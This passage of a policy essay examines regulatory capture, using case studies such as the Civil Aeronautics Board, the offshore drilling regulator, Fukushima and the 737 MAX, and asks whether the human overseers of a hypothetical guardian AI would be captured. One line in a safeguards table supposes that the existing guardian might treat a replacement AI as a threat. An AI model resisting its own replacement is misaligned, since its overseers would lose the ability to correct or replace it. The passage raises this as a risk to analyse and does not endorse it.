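Walters (2019) studied outcomes, though not for AI, by tracking every petition for a new or changed rule that three agencies received between 2000 and 2016. Businesses may have petitioned more often than other groups, but Walters found little evidence that they had captured the agencies. However, the agencies tended to use petitions to soften existing rules, which probably helped regulated companies most.

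Spending on lobbying is easier to count. In *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, published in October 2026, the American watchdog group POGO reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying the federal government in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 60% more than a year earlier. They had spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. These totals don't show what the companies asked for, and POGO notes that some companies favour more oversight.

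People have also moved between governments and AI companies. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, joined the French AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption from the AI Act that would have helped the company. A top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the leader of the US Senate, went to Microsoft, which later became the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI. Birhane and colleagues found ten prominent cases in their articles, six of them American, three British and one French. In August 2026, Beaty began a public list of such moves in *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials*. These cases show that companies have access to people who know how governments work, but not that anyone changed a policy as a result. Showing that would take the kind of comparison researchers have made for patent examiners.

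Interviewees told Wei and colleagues that industry money supports some technical staff in government, including in Congress. One interviewee said that offices with more technical knowledge are less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. This could mean that the companies are buying weaker rules, or that people who understand a technology write better ones.

### When industry influence helps, and when the charge of capture does harm

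Tai (2019), in *Harnessing Industry Influence*, argues that shielding regulators from an industry deprives them of useful information that companies produce when they try to persuade officials. Tai's *Regulatory Capture and Quality* makes a similar point with a formal model in which a company can pay for research that both informs an official and wins the official over. The company may do more research if it expects to win the official over, so making officials immune to influence could leave them worse informed. Reiss (2012) likewise points out that industry can help regulators avoid unintended harm, and would like critics to spend less time on name-calling and more on working out when close relationships help.

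Frequent meetings between officials and industry are therefore weak evidence of capture, though none of this shows that AI companies' influence has been good for the public.

Accusations of capture can also do damage. Wei and colleagues suspect that some companies make them out of self-interest, and cite L. Adler's study of how talk of capture helped justify deregulating ride-for-hire services in Boston. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) gives the risk of capture as one reason not to pass laws specifically about AI. Drawing on Stigler and Olson, Dickinson expects large technology companies to shape such laws in their own favour, and would rather rely on general law about fraud, contracts and liability for harm.

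This argument is most convincing against rules that could keep out smaller competitors, such as licensing requirements. But most of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed worried about weak regulation or none at all, and only three talked about companies using rules against their competitors. If lobbying can produce a bad law, it can also prevent a good one, so having no law may itself be a result of capture. Anyone who argues against regulation because of the risk of capture needs to show that the alternative is less vulnerable to it.

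Rules about safety can also serve companies' interests. According to Tran and colleagues, Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge (2025) argue that technical claims about AI safety can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that suit AI companies. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, which would raise their competitors' costs but not their own.

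This is a serious problem for a guardian AI, because all its restrictions would be about safety. A biotechnology company could persuade the overseers to define "safe" as whatever happens in its own laboratories, without ever opposing a ban on dangerous research.

### A guardian that briefs its overseers

If the overseers directed the guardian to brief them impartially, it would probably close several of these channels, though this is an inference.

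Flooding would stop working, because the guardian could read everything and give a villager's one-page objection as much attention as a company's 10,000-page report. The overseers would rely much less on an industry for facts. In the example of the two laboratory rules, the guardian could tell them whether the stricter rule works, and the public would gain the 30 it had lost through the officials' ignorance. Tai's tradeoff would also be less severe, since overseers could refuse private meetings with companies without losing much information. Some facts would still be missing, such as the result of an experiment that nobody has run.

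The guardian should also weaken cultural capture. Before 2007, bank regulators adopted the banks' view partly because it was plausible. They would have found it much harder to hold that view if a trusted and far better-informed adviser had shown them how the new mortgages would fail. The guardian would also have more intellectual status than any chief executive.

But the guardian couldn't settle which risks are acceptable. Suppose an exemption for virus research would save 2,000 lives through new medicines but carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of an accident that kills 10 million people. The expected number of deaths is 1,000, so an overseer who only compares expected lives would approve the exemption. Another might accept all of the guardian's figures and still refuse, because a disaster of that size could destroy whole societies or because the people at risk never agreed to it.

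Better information wouldn't necessarily make them agree. The AI policy experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different goals for regulation. Kwak expects officials to fall back on identity, status and relationships when they have to choose between competing ideas of the public interest. An overseer whose friends all work in medical research may find the 2,000 patients easier to imagine than the 10 million victims. If the guardian settled most factual disputes, interest groups would probably put more effort into influencing how officials judge the public interest.

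Tran and colleagues borrow the science policy scholar Roger Pielke's distinction between issue advocates, who present evidence that narrows the choice to a favoured policy, and honest brokers, who present evidence that widens it. A guardian could be an excellent honest broker, setting out ten ways to regulate virus research where the industry had mentioned two, but the overseers would still have to pick one.

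Overseers would also choose what to ask the guardian. They could ask "How many patients would this exemption help?" or "How could this laboratory start a pandemic?" Both questions are reasonable, and the guardian could answer either truthfully, but overseers who only asked the first would grant a lot of exemptions. This is agenda-setting, the channel that came up most often in Wei and colleagues' interviews, and it doesn't require anyone to get a fact wrong. An industry could spend years encouraging overseers to think about which air filters a laboratory needs, so that they rarely ask whether it should do the research at all.

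A standing instruction for the guardian to report important facts that the overseers did not ask about would help a great deal. However, a briefing that a person can read in an hour must leave out nearly all of the guardian's information, so the guardian needs a standard of importance to decide what to include. The overseers would have to set or approve that standard, and interest groups would have good reason to try to influence it, because it would affect every later decision. For example, changing "expected deaths" to "expected deaths within ten years" might look like a technical amendment, but it would remove most future people from every briefing.

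## Agencies called captured, and how well the charge holds

Most accusations of capture fall short of Carpenter and Moss's standard, which requires evidence that regulation shifted away from the public interest and that an interest group's efforts plausibly caused the shift. A decision that suits an industry is only a reason to look for that evidence.

Some of the most famous evidence of capture is thin. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which supervised the railroads. Olney expected the commission to satisfy the public while supervising very little, and to adopt the railroads' view as it got older. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since, but as Carpenter and Moss point out, it contains one interested person's prediction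 and no evidence of what the commission later did.

Economists have made a similar mistake with data. In 1992 W. Kip Viscusi noted that large firms stopped asking for changes to the American limits on cotton dust once they had met them. He presumed that the cost of compliance was keeping newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, public support or the difficulty of changing an American rule could explain the firms' behavior equally well. They also quote the economist Roger Noll's warning that every regulation moves income from some people to others, so anyone who looks for winners will find them.

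One favourable decision is only weak evidence of capture. Suppose honest overseers of a guardian AI would grant 40% of requests for exemptions, captured overseers would grant 60%, and the initial chance of capture is 10%. One grant would raise that chance to roughly 14%. Ten grants in a row would raise it to roughly 86%, but only if nothing else, such as a run of unusually safe requests, could explain the streak.

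The charge that broadcasters captured the Federal Radio Commission in 1927 became a textbook example, although Moss and Decker found almost no evidence for it. Ronald Coase criticised early broadcast regulation in 1959 as badly designed, but he did not claim that anyone had captured it. Carpenter and Moss think that later writers built on Coase's work and diagnosed capture too easily. Carpenter and Moss explain that the commission's refusal to widen the broadcasting band was popular because it kept costs down and protected the quality of existing broadcasts, so the stations had no need to pressure anyone.

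### The Civil Aeronautics Board

From 1938 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between American states, on which routes and at what fares. The established airlines wanted protection from newcomers, and the board provided it. In four decades it admitted no new trunk airlines (the big carriers on the main routes). Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications from companies that wanted to start scheduled domestic service, and granted none.

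The harm was unusually easy to measure because the board had no power over flights within one state, so fares on those flights gave a decent estimate of what passengers would have paid without it. In the mid-1970s, a ticket from San Francisco to Los Angeles on an airline that flew only within California cost less than half as much as a ticket from Boston to Washington, a trip of similar length.

In 1975 a Senate subcommittee under Edward Kennedy held hearings on the board's practices. Donald Baker, a senior antitrust official at the Justice Department, testified that the board's broad discretion was at fault. He said regulatory agencies had generally used such discretion to favour the companies they were meant to control.

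Although this case comes closest to Carpenter and Moss's standard, the industry's part in the policy shift is still hard to prove. Congress had told the board to promote air travel as well as regulate it, at a time when many airlines were close to failing, so board members could protect the airlines and believe they were following the law. The board also used profits from busy routes to support flights to small towns, which pleased many members of Congress. And the airlines did not get especially rich, because they couldn't compete on price and instead spent much of the money on more flights, emptier planes and better meals.

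The end of the Civil Aeronautics Board would be hard to explain if the airlines had controlled it completely. Most of them opposed deregulation, yet the board's own chairmen, John Robson and then Alfred Kahn, began to loosen its rules before Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978. The board closed at the end of 1984, and nobody has revived it. The Department of Transportation took over a few of its jobs, including subsidies for air service to small towns. Abolishing the board worked because its restrictions themselves caused the damage. The Federal Aviation Administration, which was responsible for keeping planes safe, remained in place.

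### The Minerals Management Service

On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig leased by BP, killed 11 workers. About 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped into the Gulf of Mexico. The Minerals Management Service regulated the safety of offshore drilling. It also leased the seabed to oil companies and collected royalties for the government, so it raised money from the same activity it regulated.

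Oil companies wanted access to more of the seabed and faster permits. President Obama appointed a commission on the disaster, and its chairs described its findings to Congress in *Testimony of Senator Bob Graham and the Honorable William Reilly* (Graham and Reilly, 2011). They said that industry pressure often combined with politicians' demand for revenue to push the agency to put revenue and permits above safety. They added that American offshore workers had the highest reported death rate per hour worked among five comparable countries, but the lowest reported injury rate. Companies were probably failing to report many injuries, which are much easier to hide than deaths.

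Personal ties gave the industry another way to influence the agency. *Island Operating Company, et. al* (Kendall, 2010), a report by the Interior Department's acting inspector general, found that inspectors in the agency's Lake Charles, Louisiana, office had accepted meals, places in shooting contests and, in one case, a trip on a private plane to a college football game. One inspector wrote in an email that he took gifts only from "good friends that I wouldn't write up anyway". Another carried out four inspections of a company's platforms in the summer of 2008 while negotiating a job there. The district manager told investigators, "Obviously, we're all oil industry," and said that inspectors and company staff had hunted and fished together since childhood.

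The investigators did not show that any gift changed an inspection. Owners of the platforms that Island Operating ran paid $572,500 in fines between 2004 and 2009, so inspectors were not ignoring every violation there. Most of the gifts dated from before 2007, when the agency fired a regional supervisor for accepting one and the practice dropped sharply. Federal prosecutors declined to bring charges. The investigators had finished their work three weeks before the Deepwater Horizon explosion, and it did not concern that rig.

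An earlier scandal has even less to do with drilling safety. In 2008 investigators found that members of a small group in the agency's revenue division, which operated mainly in Colorado, had accepted parties, trips and tickets from oil companies, and that two of them had sexual relationships with industry contacts. The engineers and inspectors who oversaw offshore drilling worked mostly in Louisiana.

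The strongest evidence against the capture reading is that voters and politicians had been pushing the agency towards production for about 15 years, as Carrigan shows in *Reform in Real Time*. In 1995 Congress waived royalties on many new deep-water leases, although the technology to drill there safely did not yet exist. George W. Bush opened nearly all federal waters to exploration in 2008. Obama announced a further expansion weeks before the explosion, and said that oil rigs "today generally don't cause spills".

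Public opinion moved the same way. In a 1990 Gallup poll, Americans favored putting the environment ahead of economic growth by almost four to one. By early 2010, growth led by 15 percentage points. Carrigan also counted the congressional hearings at which staff from the agency or its successors testified. Some hearings covered several topics, and the table leaves out hearings on budgets.

| Period | All hearings | Regulation | Environment | Leasing |
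|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982–1995 | 77 | 22 | 41 | 25 |
| 1996–2009 | 41 | 1 | 13 | 14 |
| 2010 | 14 | 13 | 8 | 4 |
| 2011 | 12 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| 2012 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

In the 14 years before the spill, Congress held only one hearing that dealt substantially with regulation, and it was mainly about drilling on land. Moss and Carpenter conclude that the industry did influence the agency, but that voters and legislators also favoured production and had given the agency potentially incompatible aims.

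Carrigan's evidence seems to clear the agency more than the industry. Oil companies also supported the expansion, and they could have captured the laws that the agency then faithfully applied. To settle the question, we would need to know how much of the enthusiasm in Congress came from the companies and how much from voters who wanted cheap fuel, which polls and counts of hearings can't show.

It is also unclear how much of the disaster was the regulator's fault. Graham and Reilly trace most of the mistakes to bad management at BP, Halliburton and Transocean. For example, the crew misread a pressure test that should have warned them the cement at the bottom of the well had failed. But no federal rule specified how to run that test or what counted as a pass. A more demanding agency might well have had such a rule.

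### Splitting the agency and putting it back together

Within a month of the explosion, the Interior Department announced that it would split the agency into a leasing bureau, a safety bureau, and a revenue office. Norway and Britain had already separated leasing from safety. Carrigan found the change was much smaller than it looked. The revenue division had always worked apart from the others, so it mainly got a new name. The leasing and safety bureaus kept the same computer system and the same New Orleans office, where one official expected staff to "walk down the hall" to sort out problems together. The planners identified 49 ways the two bureaus depended on each other and tried to preserve them all.

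The split also reversed the direction of earlier reforms. Interior had created the agency in 1982 because dividing the work between two bureaus had led to turf wars and cost the government hundreds of millions of dollars a year in uncollected royalties. Before the spill, hardly anyone had been talking about a conflict between leasing and safety. Members of Congress who wanted to reorganise the agency had never proposed breaking it up, and one bill would have added onshore drilling to its duties.

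New safety rules probably mattered more than the new offices. The department tightened the requirements for well design and blowout preventers, devices that are supposed to seal a well in an emergency. It also required every operator to have a plan for managing hazards. The agency had worked on such plans with the industry since the early 1990s, but they did not become compulsory until after the spill.

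In July 2026 the government undid half of the split. The Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* puts leasing and safety back into a single bureau and leaves revenue collection separate. The department gives efficiency as its main reason and says that the safety rules adopted since 2010 remain in force. It also argues that reviews of the disaster mainly blamed the companies' operations, not the structure of the old agency. Graham and Reilly's commission did blame the companies first, but it also called the agency's combined duties a conflict of interest and asked Congress for an independent safety authority, led by someone whose fixed term would not coincide with any one president's.

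Congress never created that authority. The Interior secretary had split the agency by order, and a later secretary could reverse the split the same way.

People disagree about the motive for the merger. *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*, by the environmental group NRDC, condemns it as a reversal of the reforms that followed the spill. *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that people who had investigated the old system warned of trouble for safety and environmental oversight. Jim Noe, an energy lawyer quoted in Holland & Knight's *Shrunken Offshore Energy Regulator Faces an Outsize Challenge* (2026), denies that pressure from oil companies caused the merger and says people had discussed reunification ever since the split. His denial is weak evidence, given his line of work, but nobody has shown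 that the companies caused the merger either. If Carrigan is right that the split changed little in practice, the merger may change little too. The risk is that a director responsible for both leasing and safety will find it easier to overrule the inspectors.

### Japan's nuclear regulator

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. About 150,000 people had to leave their homes. Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission under Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a doctor and former head of the country's science council. In its 2012 report, the commission called the disaster man-made and used the term "regulatory capture".

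The plant's owner, TEPCO, and the other power companies wanted to keep their reactors running without expensive alterations. They also worried that stricter rules would help people suing to close existing plants, since a new requirement might look like an admission that those plants were unsafe. Their trade association lobbied the regulators, who knew much less about the plants than the companies did. The main regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

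Kurokawa's commission found that by 2006 both the regulator and TEPCO knew that a tsunami higher than the plant's ground level could cut off all its power, but the regulator did not force the company to act. It also found that in 1993 another government body had decided that plants need not prepare for a long loss of power, and had asked the power companies to help write the justification. Of the cases in which people lost their lives or homes, this one seems to come closest to Carpenter and Moss's standard, because the commission documented what the companies wanted, what they did about it and which precautions the regulators then failed to require.

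There are two reasons for caution. Japanese governments had favoured nuclear power since the oil crises of the 1970s because the country has almost no fuel of its own, so officials had grounds to protect the industry even without lobbying. Better regulation also might not have prevented the meltdowns. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court held that the state was not liable to people who had fled. It reasoned that the tsunami was so much larger than experts had forecast that a sea wall built to the forecast would probably have failed. A dissenting judge thought that other measures, such as making the buildings watertight, could have worked.

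In 2012 Japan replaced the agency with a Nuclear Regulation Authority outside the industry ministry. The authority made every plant reapply under tougher standards. In 2024 it refused a restart for the first time, because there might be an active fault under the reactor at the Tsuruga plant. But a 2023 law removed the limit on how long reactors may operate from the law the authority administers, and gave the decision to the industry ministry. One of the authority's five commissioners voted against the change. In January 2026 TEPCO restarted a reactor for the first time since the disaster, at a plant other than Fukushima Daiichi.

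### The Federal Aviation Administration and the 737 MAX

Two of Boeing's new 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused software called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. The Democratic majority on the House transportation committee investigated for 18 months and blamed both Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the plane.

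Boeing wanted pilots of the older 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per plane if regulators required that training. Boeing therefore had a strong reason to play down MCAS, and a company pilot got the FAA to agree to leave it out of the pilots' manual.

Boeing influenced the FAA mainly through delegation. For decades the agency had let manufacturers' employees carry out some of its checks, and by the time of the MAX, Boeing staff did much of the certification work on its behalf. In a 2016 survey inside the company, 39% of respondents said they had perceived potential undue pressure. The House investigators also found cases in which FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's own engineers. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over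 the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the problem. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

Much of this was deception, which is different from capture. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not know. An official who knows a plane is dangerous and approves it anyway has been steered away from the public interest in a way that an official acting on false information has not. Congress had also repeatedly told the FAA to delegate more, most recently in a law passed weeks before the first crash. In January 2020 an expert committee appointed by the Transportation Department concluded that the delegation system was basically sound. The charge of capture best fits the decisions in which managers overruled engineers who had the facts.

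In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose more about systems like MCAS and gave the FAA a say in which company employees could act on its behalf. The agency had already taken back the job of issuing the final safety certificate for each new MAX. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a MAX in flight because workers had not put its bolts back, and the FAA limited Boeing's production. By September 2025 the agency was confident enough to let Boeing issue some of the final certificates again, in alternate weeks. This might be a sensible response to better work at the factory, but it also restores part of the arrangement that the investigators had criticised.

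### The New York Fed's bank supervisors

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises several of the largest American banks on behalf of the central bank. Some of the banks it oversaw, including Citigroup, needed rescuing in 2008. The next year the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor and former banker, to find out what had gone wrong with supervision. Beim interviewed senior staff and described an institution where people looked for consensus, hesitated to contradict their superiors and deferred too readily to the banks. Some of the staff themselves used the word "capture". Beim recommended hiring more people who would speak up.

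Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, joined the New York Fed in 2011 as one of a new group of expert examiners and began examining Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman did not have an adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Her superiors disagreed and pressed her to soften the finding, and in May 2012 the New York Fed dismissed her. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, parts of which ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published in 2014. In one recording, a senior supervisor describes a Goldman deal with a Spanish bank as "legal but shady", but the supervisors raised the matter only gently when they met Goldman's staff.

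The recordings are good evidence that supervisors were timid, which fits what Kwak calls cultural capture. They are much weaker evidence that Goldman did anything to cause that timidity, and Carpenter and Moss's standard requires showing that it did. Nobody has shown that the deal hurt the public, and people could reasonably disagree about whether Goldman's scattered rules amounted to a policy. The New York Fed said it fired Segarra for poor performance. A court dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds, without deciding who was right about Goldman.

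Beim's report may be the more useful of the two documents for anyone designing a board of overseers. Dudley asked for it himself, and its evidence came from insiders who had little to gain from exaggerating. But it stayed confidential until a government inquiry into the financial crisis released it in 2011. The recordings suggest that the habits it described continued for at least three years.

The Federal Reserve has since moved much of the authority over the largest banks from New York to a committee in Washington, so that examiners who see a bank every day no longer make the final decisions about it. More recently, the Fed has been shrinking its supervision, and in October 2025 its head of supervision, Michelle Bowman, announced plans to cut the Washington supervision staff by about 30% by the end of 2026.

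### What the cases have in common

Several of these agencies had to promote an industry as well as restrain it. The Civil Aeronautics Board had a duty to develop air travel, the Minerals Management Service earned money from drilling, and Japan's regulator answered to a ministry that wanted more nuclear power. An official in that position can favour the industry without doing anything improper, which makes capture harder to prove.

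Separating the duties doesn't reliably fix the problem. Congress removed the promotion of aviation from the FAA's mission in 1996, after an earlier crash, and the MAX failures still happened. Carrigan (2017), in *Structured to Fail*, disputes the common view that combined missions explain the financial crisis, the Gulf spill and Fukushima. Agencies with several purposes seem to perform worse on average, but splitting them can create coordination failures, such as the uncollected royalties that led to the creation of the Minerals Management Service.

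Complete separation may be impossible for a guardian's overseers. Anyone who decides on an exemption for virus research has to weigh the medicines it could produce against the pandemic it could cause. If the overseers refused to consider benefits, they would have no basis for granting any exemption.

Regulators also depended on the companies they regulated. Boeing employees certified parts of Boeing's plane, and Japanese power companies helped write the reasons for a rule that suited them. The agencies had some excuse, since they could not match the industry's staff or pay. An obedient guardian AI would remove that excuse, because it could inspect every laboratory itself and check every calculation. This is probably the greatest advantage its overseers would have over these agencies in resisting capture. They would still have to resist letting applicants define what the guardian should check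 for.

Reform usually came after a visible disaster, and warnings achieved little until people had died or lost their homes or savings. The airlines are the exception, since high fares and a determined group of reformers were enough. Moss and Carpenter describe research by Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer on how the US mine safety agency responded to accidents. Gordon and Hafer found that enforcement depended on who led the agency and on public attention, as well as on the industry's influence.

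Public attention does not last, though. Carrigan counted 20 articles on offshore oil and gas in two leading American newspapers in March 2010 and more than 200 in May, but by August the number was approaching its usual level. In May 2010, Americans favored protecting the environment over producing energy by 16 percentage points, but by the following March they favored energy production by nine points.

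Carrigan concludes from this that a mostly symbolic reform can be useful, because it satisfies the demand for action without locking in policies that people will no longer want once they calm down. That may be right if the calmer opinion is better informed, but with rare disasters it often isn't. In the 35 years before the Deepwater Horizon accident, drilling in federal waters spilled only about 121,000 barrels of oil in total, and presidents and voters concluded from this record that the danger was small. The accident then released 40 times as much. A guardian's overseers would have a worse version of this problem, since a century without a catastrophe would look the same whether their exemptions had been safe or merely lucky. This leaves open whether they could expect a smaller disaster to correct them.

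We can't infer how common capture is from these cases. We know about most of these agencies because something went wrong, and an agency that quietly resists an industry for 50 years rarely attracts an inquiry. Investigators also know in hindsight which warning turned out to matter, while the officials who ignored it may have had to pick it out from many others.

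## Would the overseers be captured? The argument premise by premise

The argument for expecting interest groups to capture a guardian AI's overseers has six premises. It is an inference from capture theory, though three recent papers on AI and government support parts of it.

1. The overseers keep discretion over decisions that are worth a great deal.
2. Some groups gain far more from such a decision than any one member of the public loses.
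3. Those groups have lawful ways to influence the overseers.
4. The groups outlast individual overseers.
5. The safeguards that limit capture in ordinary agencies are weaker here.
6. Small shifts accumulate, because nothing resets the institution.

Therefore, the overseers will in time serve some groups at the public's expense.

The first four premises are true of almost any regulator, and most regulators are probably captured only weakly, if at all. If a guardian's overseers would be captured more strongly, it must be because of premises 5 and 6.

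### Premise 1: valuable decisions

No charter could list every experiment a guardian should permit, so its overseers would need some discretion. Dean Ball, in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that a central AI regulator would become a "legal chokepoint" where any group that AI threatens could lobby for rules to slow it down. For example, a profession might ask for a rule requiring one of its licensed members to review any AI output that competes with its work. Ball thinks legislatures should settle such conflicts openly. He also asks why people who value competition elsewhere assume that regulation has to be a monopoly. A guardian would be a more extreme monopoly, because its overseers would decide about weapons and medicine as well as AI, and could forbid anyone from building a second guardian.

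Such a broad remit might also protect the overseers. Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz, whose research Moss and Carpenter describe, argue that the White House office that reviews other agencies' rules is hard to capture because it deals with every industry instead of just one. Both views could be right. An AI developer would struggle to dominate a body that also hears from armies and drug companies. But the developer only needs an exemption for itself, and the drug companies have little reason to object.

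Abundance may be a better reason to doubt the premise. A guardian that could protect the world could probably also make it very rich, and people who have everything they want may not bother to lobby. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, accepts that AI could create a superabundant world, but examines a less likely outcome in which AI radically concentrates the economy and breaks democratic institutions. Even if everyone became rich, some things would stay scarce. Two hostile states could each become a hundred times richer and still want to be better armed than the other. Abundance would probably reduce lobbying for profit and make overseers harder to tempt with money, but it would do much less to reduce pressure from states that want military advantage or movements that want to stop a technology.

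### Premise 2: concentrated gains

In the earlier example, an exemption for virus research was worth $2 billion to each of five firms and cost each member of the public about $5. Dickinson expects capture to be worst where technology changes quickly, companies know more than officials, and a few companies hold most of the resources. A guardian would remove the companies' advantage in knowledge but not in resources.

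If real dangers are rare, however, groups may gain little by rewarding officials. By the earlier calculation, when only one project in a thousand is dangerous, a firm that has to reward every lenient official will find this worthwhile only if billions of dollars are at stake. That conclusion seems right for most of the requests overseers would see, so Premise 2 is mainly about a small number of very valuable exemptions and bans.

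Interest groups would also share the danger, since a pandemic could kill a drug company's executives too. That should discourage the most reckless requests, but the groups would still make many others. An executive who accepts a one-in-a-million risk of death for $5 would, at the same rate, accept a 1-in-1,000 risk for $5,000. Most people would demand much more for such a large risk, but a bonus of several million dollars might be enough. If everyone on Earth faced the same risk, the expected death toll would be eight million.

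### Premise 3: lawful influence

Most of the channels that Wei et al. and Birhane et al. describe, such as lobbying and agenda-setting, don't require anyone to break the law. It is less clear whether interest groups would have as much influence over the overseers as politicians would. Elected governments would probably choose the overseers and might be able to remove them. Before the Deepwater Horizon spill, voters, Congress and oil companies all pushed the Minerals Management Service towards more drilling. If overseers mainly followed elected politicians, their decisions might be short-sighted, but this wouldn't necessarily be capture.

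This objection is weaker for a guardian AI because the guardian protects the whole world. The American voters who wanted cheap fuel lived in the same country as the people whose beaches the oil reached. But if an American president pressed the overseers to exempt a new American weapon, about 96% of the people at risk would live in other countries and have no vote in American elections. A national government can be an interest group even when it faithfully represents its own citizens. Companies could also influence the overseers by lobbying the governments that appoint them.

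### Premise 4: groups that outlast overseers

If overseers serve for eight years, an industry association that lasts 80 years will deal with ten successive sets of them. It can remember which arguments worked and wait for a more sympathetic board. De Chiara and Schwarz used a model to show that a long-lived firm can also build a reputation for rewarding officials who serve only briefly.

But many companies don't last long, and rapid technological change could destroy a whole industry within one overseer's term. This is a good objection for companies, but it is less convincing for states, religions and professions, some of which have been organised for centuries. An industry could also ask the overseers to ban whatever technology was about to replace it.

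Longer lives could make the premise false without making capture less likely. *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes death as a natural brake on the persistence of values and power structures. If medicine allowed an overseer to serve for 150 years, an interest group might not outlast that person, but it would have to win them over only once.

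### Premise 5: weaker safeguards

Moss and Carpenter think many agencies have "surprisingly strong immune systems" against capture. They give much of the credit to courts, journalists, public comment and outside review of proposed rules. The table compares some of the main safeguards.

| Safeguard | Ordinary agency | Guardian's overseers |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal | Legislators can abolish the agency | Abolition would remove protection against many catastrophes at once |
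| Replacement | France replaced its drug regulator after a scandal over the drug Mediator | The existing guardian might treat a new one as a threat |
| Rival agencies | Other regulators can investigate or try a different policy | Perhaps no other body does the same work |
| Courts | Judges can overturn a badly supported decision | Judges may be unable to see or understand the evidence |
| Press | Reporters can talk to inspectors, victims and competitors | There are few insiders, and much of the work is secret |
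| Visible disasters | A crash or spill can lead to reform | The first visible disaster may be too large to recover from |

Rival regulators help partly because people can compare their results. Critics of the Civil Aeronautics Board could point to much cheaper flights within California, which the board didn't control. If a guardian covered the whole world, nobody could point to a place with different rules.

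Courts are a limited check even on ordinary agencies. Drawing on work by Elizabeth Magill, Moss and Carpenter note that judges can act only after a regulation is in place, and only if someone with the legal right to sue does so. An exemption that adds a tiny risk to everyone's life may not give anyone that right. If an exempted laboratory has already released a virus, a court can't undo the damage.

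Journalists have helped weakly organised groups to win. In 1980 Congress created Superfund, a programme to clean up toxic waste, over strong objections from the chemical industry. The public had learned of the danger from news reports about Love Canal, a contaminated neighbourhood. Opponents of a virus exemption might have no such coverage to help them until after a pandemic.

#### Safeguards that fail together

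An ordinary regulator can stay under control even if one safeguard is weak. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) gives the example of a central bank. Even if the bank explains its reasoning badly, legislators can question its leaders about inflation and eventually replace them. But all these safeguards depend on outsiders being able to judge how well the bank is doing. Rost argues that if a superintelligence governed, outsiders would lose this ability, and the safeguards would all weaken at once.

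Whether safeguards fail independently could make a large difference. Suppose each of three safeguards misses a bad decision 30% of the time. All three would miss it 2.7% of the time if they fail independently, but 30% of the time if they always fail together.

Rost writes about an AI that holds authority itself, whereas a guardian only carries out its overseers' directions. The overseers are human, so judges and journalists can understand their motives. But the overseers would rely on the guardian's analysis, and a judge might be unable to verify it without similar help. Whether Rost's argument applies therefore depends on who can question the guardian. If courts and journalists could do so freely, they might check the overseers better than they check any agency today. If only the overseers could, they would have an enormous advantage over everyone meant to check them.

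#### Overseers who don't need the public

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe another safeguard in *Gradual Disempowerment*. States serve their citizens partly because they need them to pay taxes, work and fight in the army, and even a dictator needs police who are willing to obey. The need for educated workers and motivated soldiers has encouraged governments to build schools and extend political rights.

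Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that relies on AI to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and can be less attentive to their citizens. They argue that if AI did most of the work, paid most of the taxes and staffed the security forces, governments would have less reason to care what people wanted.

A guardian's overseers might need the public even less. An agency head who loses public trust may face a smaller budget, resignations and companies that ignore the rules. Overseers who lost that trust could carry on much as before if the guardian still obeyed them. They might still be conscientious, but an overseer tempted to favour a group would have one less reason to refuse.

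Dependence on citizens can't fully explain good government, though. Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and remains a responsive democracy, probably in part because it had strong institutions before it found the oil. A guardian's overseers might also behave well for a long time if their institution was strong from the start.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that using one institution to correct another can simply move the problem. If governments supervised the overseers, interest groups would have more reason to influence governments, which would themselves depend on the guardian for protection.

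#### Strong capture seems to be rare

Moss and Carpenter find little credible evidence of strong capture, even though Stigler had a simple argument that capture was nearly inevitable. This is a good reason to be suspicious of another simple argument for the same conclusion.

However, the lack of evidence is less reassuring than it seems. As Wallach points out, Carpenter and Moss concede that perhaps no case uncontroversially meets their standard. Strong capture could also be rare because of safeguards that would be weaker if premise 5 is true.

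Suppose, for illustration, that an agency has a 1% chance each year of becoming strongly captured, and a captured agency has a 10% chance each year of recovering. In the long run, the agency will be captured about 9% of the time. If the chance of recovery falls to 0.1%, it will be captured about 91% of the time, even though the yearly chance of capture hasn't changed. The long-run share of time spent captured is a/(a + b), where a is the yearly chance of capture and b is the yearly chance of recovery. A good record among agencies that can recover is therefore weak evidence that an institution unable to recover would do as well.

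#### Could the guardian expose the influence?

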